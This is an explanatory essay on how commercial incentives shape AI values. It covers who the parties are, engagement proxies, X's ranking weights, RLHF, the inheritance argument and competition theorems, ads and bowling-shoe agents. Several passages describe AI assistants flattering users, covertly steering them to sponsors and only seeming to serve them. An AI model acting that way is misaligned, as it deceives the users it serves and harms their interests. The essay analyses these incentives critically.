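# Whose values do commercial incentives put into AI systems: users', deployers' or someone else's?

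## The parties to a commercial AI system and how their preferences reach it

Companies build most of the artificial intelligence that people encounter in daily life, including chatbots, social media feeds, and assistants in shopping and office software. They build it to earn money, directly through subscriptions and licences or indirectly through advertising and sales. A system's behaviour depends on decisions that staff make while training and running it, and those decisions depend partly on who pays and for what. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argue that competition will give AI human values because companies have to please their customers (the "inheritance argument"). Critics doubt that customers are the ones companies serve, or that what sells reflects what people value.

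Different people and firms can choose, pay for and use the same AI system. With a loaf of bread, one person usually does all three, or buys it for their household. The parties to an AI system can want different things, so "it serves the customer" may be true of one of them and false of the rest.

### Who the parties are

The *user* is the person who interacts with the system, whether or not that person pays. The *buyer* is the person or organisation that pays for it. When an employer buys a writing assistant, the staff are the users. An *advertiser* pays to reach the users. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* puts the system in front of users. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, or the deployer can be a separate business that builds its own product on the developer's model. *Affected people* are those whose lives the system changes even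 though they neither use nor buy it.

A grocery assistant involves all six parties. Instacart, a North American grocery delivery company, offers supermarkets a chat assistant called Cart Assistant, which suggests meals and fills an online basket. The user is the person deciding what to cook. The buyer is the supermarket chain, such as Food Bazaar or Woodman's. Instacart is the deployer because it runs and upgrades the system, but the supermarket shares that role because it puts the assistant on its own site under its own brand and chooses the name, tone of voice and recipe content. The assistant runs on what Instacart calls "foundational models", meaning large general-purpose models. Instacart does not name their developer, but eWeek's *OpenAI, Instacart Launch Full Grocery Shopping Inside ChatGPT* reports that the company uses OpenAI's programming interfaces for customer-facing features.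 The affected people include the workers paid through Instacart to collect the orders, and the food makers whose products the assistant does not suggest.

Advertisers become a party through Clementine, the version of the same technology on Instacart's own marketplace. Instacart's blog post *Building for Value* said the assistant had no ads "by design" and that the company would shape sponsored content around how people came to use the tool. In December 2026, Instacart was testing ads in Clementine for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026).

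Most of the time these parties want the same thing, an assistant that finds the groceries the user wants, but they differ on details. For example, Instacart tells prospective buyers of Cart Assistant that when it generates a recipe, it gives priority to the retailer's own recipes where there are any. This benefits the retailer, while the user may not mind or may not know about it.

The user also has the least control. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that developers decide a system's behaviour, persona, memory and engagement settings, while users cannot inspect the training data or check for themselves that the system works in their interest. Where one firm develops a system and another deploys it, Lange assigns the duties to whichever firm holds the relevant control. Lange builds on a scheme by Gabriel and Keeling with four parties (the AI system, the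 user, the developer and society), in which a system can fail by advancing the developer's interests at the user's expense. That scheme has no separate place for an advertiser or for a buyer, such as a supermarket chain that signs the contract for a system. Both are also missing from the formula that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "broad bounds set by society", and then "user choice".

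### Three things "values" can mean

Suppose a man orders ice cream most nights, tells an AI assistant that he wants to cut down on sugar, and has undiagnosed early diabetes. What he does, what he says he wants on reflection and what is good for him all differ, and the assistant could act on any one of them and neglect the others.

*Revealed preferences* are what people's behaviour suggests they want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that they are practical to use because the data exist and economists have long worked with such data. One serious objection is that many different goals could explain the same behaviour, which makes behaviour an unreliable guide to what people want. It also doesn't show what they want in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies. People sometimes act out of addiction or ignorance, and sometimes they want to harm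 others. People who have had little may also have learned to ask for little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

*Considered preferences* are what people say they want when they reflect. Gabriel's nearest category is more demanding, since it covers what a person *would* want if rational and fully informed. Nobody can observe that directly, so someone has to infer it by correcting observed behaviour, which gives them power over the result. Some people would also still have harmful aims even if they were fully informed.

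The third meaning is well-being, which includes health, security, education and friendships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core of well-being than about most moral questions. But well-being still cannot settle conflicts between people, since stealing may be in the thief's interest. Gabriel turns to moral principles for those conflicts.

A purchase or a click is direct evidence of the first meaning only, though it is some indirect evidence of the other two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about all three. It concludes that preferences can be *proxies* for values but should not be the target. A proxy is a measurable signal that someone optimises in place of what is wanted. Commercial AI has to rely on proxies such as taps on a screen, which any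 company can log, because no company can log well-being.

### From a preference to a behaviour

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a study of recommender systems (the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user), found that staff in its cases commonly named an outcome they cared about, turned it into a metric, and used the metric to adjust the system's recommendations. Much the same happens with chatbots. To see who decides what, it helps to start a step earlier, with the collection of signals, and continue to the test before launch.

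The company decides which signals to collect. A feed records clicks, replies and watch time, together called *engagement*. A chatbot may offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or show two answers and ask which is better. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, that some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models. Much of the training data for the best-known models comes from paid workers instead. The developer hires a data vendor, and the two agree on long written instructions about what counts as a good answer. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as worth about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches. The preferences in this data come from employees or contractors following the developer's rules, not from users or buyers.

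Next, a team chooses the proxy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) stresses that people working in teams choose and evaluate a recommender's objectives, so how those teams work greatly affects what users see. Teams usually choose a blend of engagement measures. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch out of temptation, so engagement can be a poor guide to what they value. How badly it misleads in practice is an empirical question.

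The proxy then has to change the system's behaviour. In a recommender, software first gathers a pool of candidate items, then scores each one, then re-orders the top of the list for variety. The scoring step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, such as liking it or replying to it. A model learns to predict these probabilities from data. Each w is a weight that the company sets by hand for that action.

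X, formerly Twitter, has published such numbers. It released the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and has since updated it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's walk-through of the newer code, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators −234. If a post had, to use invented figures, a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, the like and the reply would each add 0.05 and the report would subtract 0.234. The post would score below zero and rank behind every post with a positive score. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and rare actions need large weights to count at all, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, because somebody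 at X decided that conversation between them was worth that much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release, noted that platforms change their weights often.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) presents a model in which a predicted action, such as a reply, reflects the item's true value to the user, the user's bias towards that kind of action, statistical noise, and the effort producers put into provoking it. The paper defines true value as how the user would value the item on reflection. A company that puts more weight on replies therefore gives more weight to all four factors.

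Chatbots write new text instead of ranking a fixed stock of items, so they need a different method. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects comparisons between pairs of answers and uses them to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

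The scores rest on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The predicted odds depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1.1 means about three to one, and a gap of 2.2 means about nine to one. The reward model is trained on pairs in which a rater has already chosen, and its penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. A probability of 75% gives a penalty of 0.29, while 25% gives a penalty of 1.39 and a larger correction.

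Developers usually keep only which answer the rater preferred and discard how strongly. Disagreement between people is lost too. A gap of 1.1 between two answers' reward scores fits equally well whether everyone wavers and picks answer 1 three times out of four, or three-quarters of people always want answer 1 and the rest never do. In the second case, a quarter of people get an answer they dislike. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, therefore treat reward models as targets for optimisation, not as accurate representations of human values. They say the organisation that builds the application should explain whose preferences count, and how much.

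RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. The human comparisons in RLHF mostly shape style, tone and preferences that are hard to write down, and flattery and salesmanship would show in those same qualities.

The last step is a launch test, often an A/B test. The company gives a random share of users the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the figures it cares about, such as return visits, sales or complaints. Managers choose the figures and decide what counts as success. Users influence the result through their average behaviour, so a version they complain about can still pass if they keep coming back. A buyer such as a supermarket has a cruder influence, because it can refuse the product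 or ask for changes. Effects on anyone else are considered only if a member of staff thinks to measure them.

### One question, three winning answers

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice of proxy. A woman asks a grocery assistant for a low-salt dinner for her father, who has high blood pressure. The assistant can give one of three answers. A is a complete recipe, warmly written. B is a shorter recipe with an offer to plan the rest of the week tomorrow. C is a recipe built around a sponsor's sauce. The company's models predict the following:

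| Answer | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance of a return visit | Expected ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | $0.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | $0.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | $0.05 |

A company that optimises for thumbs-up ratings gives answer A, one that optimises for return visits gives B, and one that optimises for ad revenue gives C, even though the woman, her question and the underlying model are the same. None of the columns records whether the dinner was low in salt, which is what she asked for and what matters to her father, who is neither the user nor the buyer.

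Real companies combine these signals, so the result depends on how they weight them. If a company counts only thumbs-up and return visits, B overtakes A once a return visit weighs more than twice as much as a thumbs-up. If it counts only money, thumbs-up no longer matter, and A can never win because B always brings more people back. C earns five cents now but brings 0.15 fewer return visits than B, so C then wins whenever a return visit is worth less than about 33 cents.

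Competition can move that threshold. Suppose a rival offers the same help without the sponsored sauce, and C's chance of a return visit falls from 0.45 to 0.30. C then wins only if a visit is worth less than about 17 cents.

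## The case that competition passes on customers' values

In the invented grocery example, sponsorship paid less once a rival offered the same dinners without the sponsor's sauce. The inheritance argument applies that reasoning to everything an AI system does. A company that puts something ahead of its customers' wishes loses some customers to a company that doesn't, so after a few rounds of competition the systems still on sale are the ones customers prefer.

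*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) restates the textbook economic theorem that if a market is competitive and free of certain failures, no reallocation could help one person without hurting another. The failures include a dominant seller, harm to outsiders, and poor information. Goldstein and Salib also note that the theorem concerns revealed preferences and measures value in money, which can differ from welfare. So even an AI market that worked perfectly would pass on only the preferences people show by what they buy, weighted by what they can spend.

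### The argument in premises

Hanson set out the argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay against a proposed six-month pause in AI research. Barnett has made a similar case that gives more weight to regulation. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Many organisations supply AI, and the best systems in each area have rivals that are about as good.
2. Customers move to whatever gives them more of what they want, and companies that ignore this lose out.
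3. A system's values show in its everyday behaviour, and companies can test that behaviour in unusual situations and change it.
4. When a system behaves badly, its maker and its customers bear most of the cost, so both have reason to watch for trouble. The law can deal with the rest.
5. Makers and customers therefore roughly choose the values that AI systems act on.
6. Systems under steady pressure to act as if they share human values will mostly come to have those values, and will hand them on to the systems they help to build.

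Premise 6 goes well beyond the others because it is about what an AI system is like inside. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson defended this premise to the AI researcher Katja Grace. Hanson said that an AI succeeds as a product by acting as if it has our values, and that people raise children the same way, pressing them to behave as though they share the family's values until they eventually do. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, Hanson lists some of what people are now passing on, including laughter, friendship, markets and law.

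Hanson expects AI to start with these values but not to keep them. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, he expects distant descendants, human or artificial, to hold values that would seem very strange today, and he prefers that future to one in which people stop change to protect their values.

Barnett disputes the assumption, common among people who worry about AI, that the first team to build human-level AI will give it the team's own values. Barnett doubts there will be a clear "first" system. More likely, companies will sell a long series of gradually more capable products, and customers and regulators will put pressure on the companies over each one, as they did over GPT-4. Developers' own values would then matter fairly little, and market structure and law would matter more than any one chief executive's character.

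Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) offer some evidence for premise 3 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, and wrote the essay to answer people who expect such work to end in catastrophe. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable and more compliant with users' instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They credit an ordinary process in which OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

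The trend is real, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 as a research model, not a product, and much of the later improvement came from RLHF and related training. This history is good evidence that developers who want a system to do what users ask can get it to do so. It is weaker evidence of why developers want this, or of what they do when obeying users would cost them money.

### Makers "and" customers

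Hanson writes in the Quillette essay that "the organisations who make them" and "the customers who use them" roughly choose an AI's values. That doesn't settle whose values win, and "customers who use them" treats the buyer and the user as the same. Hanson's sentence would be true of Cart Assistant whether the supermarket's, the shopper's or Instacart's values won.

Premise 4 has the same weakness. A mistake hurts the maker when a customer notices it and then leaves, complains or sues. If the customer never notices, they alone bear the harm, and the maker may even profit.

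Hanson concedes that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, or to hurt everyone a little through things like pollution, but he writes that "such cases are rare". He gives no figures, and cheating that customers can't see is hard to count. He also expects what economists call agency rents. A manager can serve himself a little when owners can't easily follow what he does, and an AI could do the same. Hanson is writing about AIs serving their own interests, but a company that runs an assistant for people who can't follow the assistant's work is in much the same position as the manager.

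Barnett makes larger concessions, accepting that AI costs less per customer to train and run as a firm grows, so the field may end up with a few firms that are hard to unseat or, in the extreme case, a government monopoly. Developers may also become rich enough to have outsized political power. Barnett judges that none of this overturns the argument, though it bears directly on premise 1 and on whether users can leave in practice.

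Barnett's other concession is that he expects people buying AI to want it to work for them rather than for humanity at large, just as someone hiring a worker would. He notes that gifts and charity made up about 3.1% of the typical American household's spending in 2019. AI that does what people want would, to a first approximation, make them much richer, but people today are already far richer than their ancestors and have not become selfless. Most people dislike animal suffering and still buy meat.

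Barnett's prediction that AI will take on human values means only that AI will serve what individual people want for themselves, their families and their friends, within the limits of law and custom. That makes the prediction easier to believe, but much less comforting to anyone who hoped "human values" meant moral ideals.

### A mathematical version

In the Quillette essay, Hanson remarks that advertisers and game designers have been able to out-think individuals for decades, and that listening to many competing persuaders is what protects people, if anything does. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) formalize a very similar idea as theorems in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*.

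A user, Alice, must choose an action, and the best choice depends on a fact she cannot observe. Several AI companies have information about that fact, and each has its own preferences about what Alice does. Each company first commits to a "conversation rule", a fixed policy for how its model replies to anything she might write. This commitment represents training and releasing a model. Alice knows the rules, questions the models, updates her beliefs and then acts. Her action and the hidden fact determine everyone's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1.

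A company in this game has no subscriptions to win, and its payoff depends on what Alice does, even when she took a rival's advice. In that respect the setting is harsher for users than Hanson's market, where companies want the customer's business for its own sake.

The theorems need one condition. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that for every action a and every state of the world y

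| w₁U₁(a,y) + w₂U₂(a,y) + … + wₖUₖ(a,y) + c − u(a,y) | ≤ ε

Here u is Alice's payoff, each U is one company's payoff, c is a constant that shifts the scale up or down, and ε is the largest error. In words, some weighted average of the companies' preferences has to come close to Alice's. Mathematicians call the set of all these averages the convex hull. With three companies, the hull can be pictured as a triangle with a company at each corner. Alice has to be inside the triangle or near it, but she can be far from every corner.

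Collina and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who consult medical models made or sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies A and B each sell a drug and offer a model. Half of all patients do better on drug A and half on drug B, but the doctor can't tell which are which. The right drug is worth 0.7 to a patient and the wrong one 0.5, and the doctor cares only about the patient's benefit. Each company also cares about the patient, but gains an extra 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug.

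The average of the two companies' payoffs matches the doctor's preferences, although neither company's payoff does on its own. Each prescription gives one company a bonus of 0.3 and the other nothing, so the average payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.15 whichever drug the doctor picks. Setting c to −0.15 removes the extra 0.15, so ε is zero.

Now suppose the doctor relies on company A's model, which recommends drug A for everyone. Company B could release an honest model instead, and the doctor would switch to it. The average payoffs per patient are:

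| | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A for everyone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The right drug for each patient | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Company B gains 0.25 by being honest, so company A's steering can't last.

The general proof works the same way. It looks at Nash equilibria, situations in which no company could do better by changing its own model alone. Suppose that in one of these Alice were more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned model. Any company could switch to the aligned model, which would raise her payoff by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the companies' payoffs is within ε of Alice's payoff both before and after the switch, so it would rise too, and at least one company would gain by switching. That can't happen in an equilibrium, so Alice can be at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned model.

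Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the first, Alice consults all the models before acting, and the 2ε bound holds as long as a single perfectly aligned model could have taught her the best action. In the second, Alice reports her beliefs honestly and doesn't always choose the best option, but picks good options more often than bad ones. If her information and the models' information overlap in the right way, she falls short of the best achievable result by at most 2ε plus some terms for errors of estimation and choice. In the third, she tries all the models, picks the best one and sticks to it, and the 2ε bound needs no extra assumption about information.

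The third version is the closest to how firms buy software. In the paper, Alice "or her employer" might sign with one company after a trial. Which of them signs doesn't matter to Collina and colleagues' argument, but it matters a lot to whose values win. If the employer runs the trial and judges the models by its own payoff, then the u in the formula is the employer's, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the staff.

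The companies also have to respond to one another, since consulting several biased sources is not enough by itself. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, and the defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence passes off half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, when 2 was possible.

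To test whether the condition is ever met, the researchers built 100 imperfect imitations of a target, each a language model with a differently worded prompt, and compared the best single imitation with the best weighted average. With weights adding up to 1, the weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single imitation's on 1,000 ethical scenarios and about 71% lower on film ratings. An unweighted average did badly, and on films it was worse than the best single imitation. The target for the films was real viewers' average ratings, but for the ethical scenarios it was another language model, told to judge like an ordinary person.

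They also used American opinion polls, where nine language models represented the companies and randomly chosen survey respondents represented Alice. The best weighted combination of models fitted people's answers better than the best single model. They then computed equilibria in small games with up to six companies. Alice never did worse than the bound and often did better, and in most cases much of the gain came when a second company joined.

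These results are encouraging about the general idea, but they don't show that the theorems' condition holds in practice. The opinion and rating tests measure average error, while ε in the condition is the largest error over all actions and states. A set of models could fit Alice well on most questions but badly on the one where a company has the most to gain. The small games measure something closer to ε, but the researchers made up most of the payoffs.

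Alice also stands for one person, or for many people who all want the same thing. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users who want different things. If companies can give each user a different model, and a version of the condition holds for every user, then every user keeps roughly the same guarantee. If each company must release one model for everybody, the guarantee can collapse. In the paper's example, each of two companies would like one user to know the truth, but cares more that the other user doesn't. Since a shared model can't inform one user without informing the other, in equilibrium neither company informs either user, although both users would have been better off informed.

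### Biases that all the companies share

In the drug example, the biases cancelled because each company's gain was the other's loss. In a second example, the doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug at all. For half of the patients, a drug is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.5, while for the other half, a drug is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.6. Every company now gets its bonus of 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug.

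A doctor with no further information prescribes to everyone, because prescribing averages 0.60 and waiting averages 0.55. An honest model would raise the doctor's average to 0.65 by sparing the second group a drug they don't need. But each company's payoff would fall from 0.90 to 0.80, so none of them offers it. Every company keeping quiet is therefore a stable equilibrium.

A tenth company with the same bonus would change nothing, because the average of ten identical biases is the same bias. In the formula, ε stays at 0.15 however many companies join. A company with a different financial interest would help. Suppose a health insurer offered a model and got a bonus of 0.3 whenever the doctor waited. The insurer's payoff would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 if the doctor had honest advice, so the insurer would supply it. Competition protects the user here because the companies' interests vary, and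 the number of companies is a poor guide to how much they vary.

Collina and colleagues give another reason to expect cancellation. Developers may all be aiming at the user's preferences and missing in random directions. They prove that the plain average of enough such models comes close to the target, but the number needed can be large. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives 415 models for 95% confidence. A well-weighted average might need far fewer. The proof also assumes that the errors are independent and centred on what the user wants.

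Users of commercial chatbots may not be able to escape a model's flaws by switching to a rival. Competing companies that earn more when people use their products more all have a reason to encourage use. Developers also train their models in similar ways. If human raters everywhere prefer a little flattery, every developer that trains on ratings will tend to produce a flattering model, and a user who switches will find another one. Even Barnett and colleagues, who are optimists on this question, name sycophancy among the most plausible future risks from AI.

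### Seeming to serve

Customers can only reward what they can see, and a company can make an answer look better without making it better. Hanson himself claimed that *acting* as if it shares our values helps sell an AI. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Grace objected that ChatGPT can briefly pretend to care.

Hanson responded to a related worry about whether AIs would have real experiences. He said customers who cared would buy AIs that seemed to have them, and the easiest way to make an AI seem to have experiences might be to give it real ones. Grace doubted that buyers would think about it much. Hanson's argument is more convincing when applied to usefulness, because over a year of daily work, the easiest way to look like a good programming assistant is probably to write programs that run.

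Competition works less well when users seldom find out that an answer was bad. Suppose an assistant steers people towards a sponsor in one answer out of twenty, and a user asks it five questions a day. If the user can check every answer, as with code that either runs or doesn't, they will find a bad one about every four days. If they can check only one answer in ten, they will find one about every forty days, and it will look like an honest mistake. For some advice, such as whether to change careers, a user may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

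Testing can make up for some of this. A reviewer with thousands of prepared questions would find the one-in-twenty pattern in an afternoon, provided they knew the right answers. Hanson relies heavily on such checks. He says in the Quillette essay that the organisations supplying AI monitor and test it in great detail, since testing is cheap and they are liable for damage, and he wants them to test for deception in particular. But those testers work for the maker. A buyer runs its own trials and looks for what it wants, so a supermarket might check whether shoppers buy more. Patching after release is similarly limited, because a developer can patch only what somebody has noticed.

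The formal version doesn't address this objection. Collina and colleagues assume that Alice knows how each model behaves and draws the correct conclusion from its answers, so those answers can leave out information but can't mislead her. They call their analysis "highly stylized" and want guarantees that don't depend on such implausibly good reasoning.

### Whether companies can build what customers want

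The inheritance argument is about what companies have reason to build, not whether they know how to build it. People who discuss AI risk often treat the second question under the name "alignment by default", which covers three theses. The strongest is that ordinary training techniques will produce AI that does what its developers intend. A weaker one is that these techniques may fall short, but companies competing to sell reliable products will find whatever else is needed. The weakest is that markets may fall short too, but familiar regulation, such as liability law and safety standards, will correct this.

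Barnett separates the two questions, predicting that markets and regulation will shape AI values *if* someone solves the technical problem. Hanson's essay combines them in the word "chosen". In the comments on *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?*, one reader called that word the crux of the disagreement, arguing that current technology doesn't let anyone choose an AI's values even roughly. Another replied that GPT-4 after RLHF was clearly closer to what people want than the raw model.

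Both could be right, since GPT-4's good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't show how a much more capable system would behave in situations nobody has tried. The market thesis is strongest where failures are frequent and visible. A model that ignores instructions won't sell, so companies will pay to fix it. They earn much less from preventing a failure that is rare, that would appear only in some later system, or that would mostly harm third parties.

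The theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also depends on what companies know how to build. Its proof relies on a company that could switch to a perfectly aligned model and would gain by doing so. If no company knows how to make such a model, none can switch, however much a customer would pay for it.

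## The case that AI serves whoever deploys it and pays for it

The inheritance argument starts from the customer, but its critics start from whoever instructs the system. Suppose a passenger whose flight has been cancelled opens an airline's chat assistant. The airline owes her a cash refund but would rather give her a voucher. In the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for a model and that users normally don't see, the airline has instructed the assistant to offer a voucher first and to explain refunds to anyone who asks. The assistant replies quickly and politely, everything it tells her is true, and she ends up with a voucher.

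On this view, the AI assistant is the airline's agent, just as a shop assistant works for the shop. Good shop assistants listen closely to what customers want, because that is how shops make sales. The airline cares about the passenger's wishes until respecting them costs more than it brings in. The argument assumes only that the airline cares about income, not that it is malicious or has political or moral aims of its own.

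### Trading users against advertisers

A *two-sided market* is one in which a company serves two groups that need each other. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole gave the standard account in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), with payment cards as a leading example. Shoppers want a card that shops accept, and shops want to accept the card that shoppers carry. The card company's profit is

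profit = (p₁ + p₂ − c) × D₁(p₁) × D₂(p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the charges per transaction to shoppers and shops, c is the cost per transaction, and D₁ and D₂ measure how many shoppers and shops take part at those charges. A company that takes 2% from shops and hands 1% back to shoppers has the same margin as one that takes 1% from shops and gives nothing back, but it may handle far more transactions. The company therefore has to decide how to divide its charges between the two sides, and it often gives the better deal to the side it would lose more easily.

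Users of a free chatbot pay no money, but they give up some of their attention to ads and may get worse answers. Suppose a chatbot shows two ads in an average conversation and its owner is considering a third. If advertisers pay the same for every ad, income per user rises by half, so the third ad is profitable as long as fewer than a third of users leave. If 10% leave, total income still rises by 35%. The other 90% dislike the extra ad, but their annoyance doesn't affect the decision because they stayed.

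### Quality for the customer about to leave

The same thing happens without advertisers. Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist selling one product at one price chooses its quality to suit the *marginal* customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. If n people buy, and an improvement is worth v₁ to the keenest of them and vₙ to the least keen, then

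extra revenue for the company = n × vₙ

extra value for its customers = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

If the company raises its price by more than the improvement is worth to the least keen buyer, that buyer will leave. The improvement's value to other buyers makes no difference to the company.

Suppose a chatbot has ten possible subscribers. Four regular users would pay up to $30 a month, and six casual users would pay up to $20. The company charges everyone $20, because ten subscriptions at $20 bring in more than four at $30. It is considering two changes:

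| Change | Worth to each regular user | Worth to each casual user | Worth to all ten | Cost to the company | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers for errors | $6 | $1 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| A chattier personality | −$3 | $3 | $6 | $10 | $30 |

The company doesn't build error checking, even though it is worth more than it costs, because casual users would leave if the price rose by more than $1. It does build the chattier personality, which is worth less than it costs, because it can then raise the price by $3. Regular users now pay $23 for something worth $27 to them, so they are worse off than before but still have no reason to cancel.

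Spence's result doesn't mean that quality is always too low or that companies always favor casual users. If professional programmers are the quickest to switch between models, companies will cater to them. The result also depends on everyone getting the same product. A company that could sell error checking separately for $6 would do so, because four regular users would bring in $24 against a cost of $8. Chatbot companies do sell several plans, which solves part of Spence's problem but also gives them a reason to limit the quality of the cheaper plans.

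### Plans with ads and plans without

When OpenAI announced ads in February 2026, users could avoid them by upgrading to a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model this kind of menu. A single platform chooses three things for each plan: the quality of the answers q, the amount of advertising α (from 0 to 1), and the price T. Consumers differ only in how much they value quality, which the model represents by a number θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

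consumer's benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

platform's profit from that consumer = T + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The symbol δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys, either because sponsorship makes advice less useful or because users trust the assistant less and hold back information. The last term in the platform's profit is the cost of computing, and the two before it are advertising income, part of which (λqα) grows with the quality of the service. Ji and colleagues reason that a better assistant learns more about what the user wants, which makes it easier to match the user with an ad.

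With subscriptions alone, the platform in this model gives nothing useful to the half of consumers who value quality least. It could serve some of them at a profit, but people would switch from the expensive plan to a decent cheap one. Advertising gives the platform more reason to serve these consumers well, because better service also brings in ad money.

For one set of values that Ji and colleagues plot (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15), their formulas give the following results:

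| Consumers, from least to most keen on quality | Ads they see | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | Full | No useful service either way |
| Next 42% | Full | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some | Worse off |
| Top 15% | None | Same service, at a price 5–8% higher |

People on the top plan lose even though they never see an ad, because ads make the middle plans worse. Switching down becomes less attractive, so the platform can charge more for the ad-free plan. In this example, consumers as a group lose about a sixth of their total benefit. The platform gains more than they lose, and Ji and colleagues prove that this holds whenever ad-free and ad-supported plans coexist in their main model.

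Limiting ads can help or hurt consumers. If ads do more damage (δ = 0.9) but better service also attracts more ad money, a cap at 78% of full advertising gives consumers 18% more benefit than a complete ban and 55% more than no limit. But when some people get no useful service even with ads, as in the table, a slight limit on ads makes consumers worse off as a group, because it removes money that was paying for service at the bottom. With the table's values, a complete ban would still leave consumers better off than unlimited ads.

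Ji and colleagues assume the values of δ and λ and don't estimate them for any real chatbot, so the percentages are illustrations. They also assume the platform is a monopoly, and a rival with a cheap ad-free plan would make it harder to charge premium users more. The model does show that advertising can be good for many users who would otherwise get nothing, and that a company can make other users worse off without deceiving anyone, since everyone in the model knows how good each plan is.

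### Advice the user cannot check

People often don't know how good the advice they got was. Suppose a travel assistant can recommend either of two hotels. The first is worth $30 more to the user, but the second pays the assistant's owner a $15 commission. If the owner expects to earn $100 from this user in future, recommending the second hotel is more profitable as long as the chance that she notices and leaves is below 15%. Her $30 loss doesn't enter the calculation, except that a bigger loss may be easier to notice.

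Google was still a research project at Stanford when Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone use distracts drivers, and they thought a search engine that took money from phone advertisers would have trouble justifying that result. They also worried that a search engine could slightly raise the ranking of friendly companies, and that this would be very hard to detect. They wrote this long before experiments on sponsored chatbot answers, but they knew how easy such a change would be to make.

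An assistant that books or buys things for people gives its owner more chances to steer their choices. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and has access to the platform's own data, but it may steer users towards what suits the platform or leave out what other platforms offer. Shahidi and colleagues expect specialised agents built into one platform to carry the highest risk of steering and to be the hardest to inspect. Instacart's grocery assistants fit that description.

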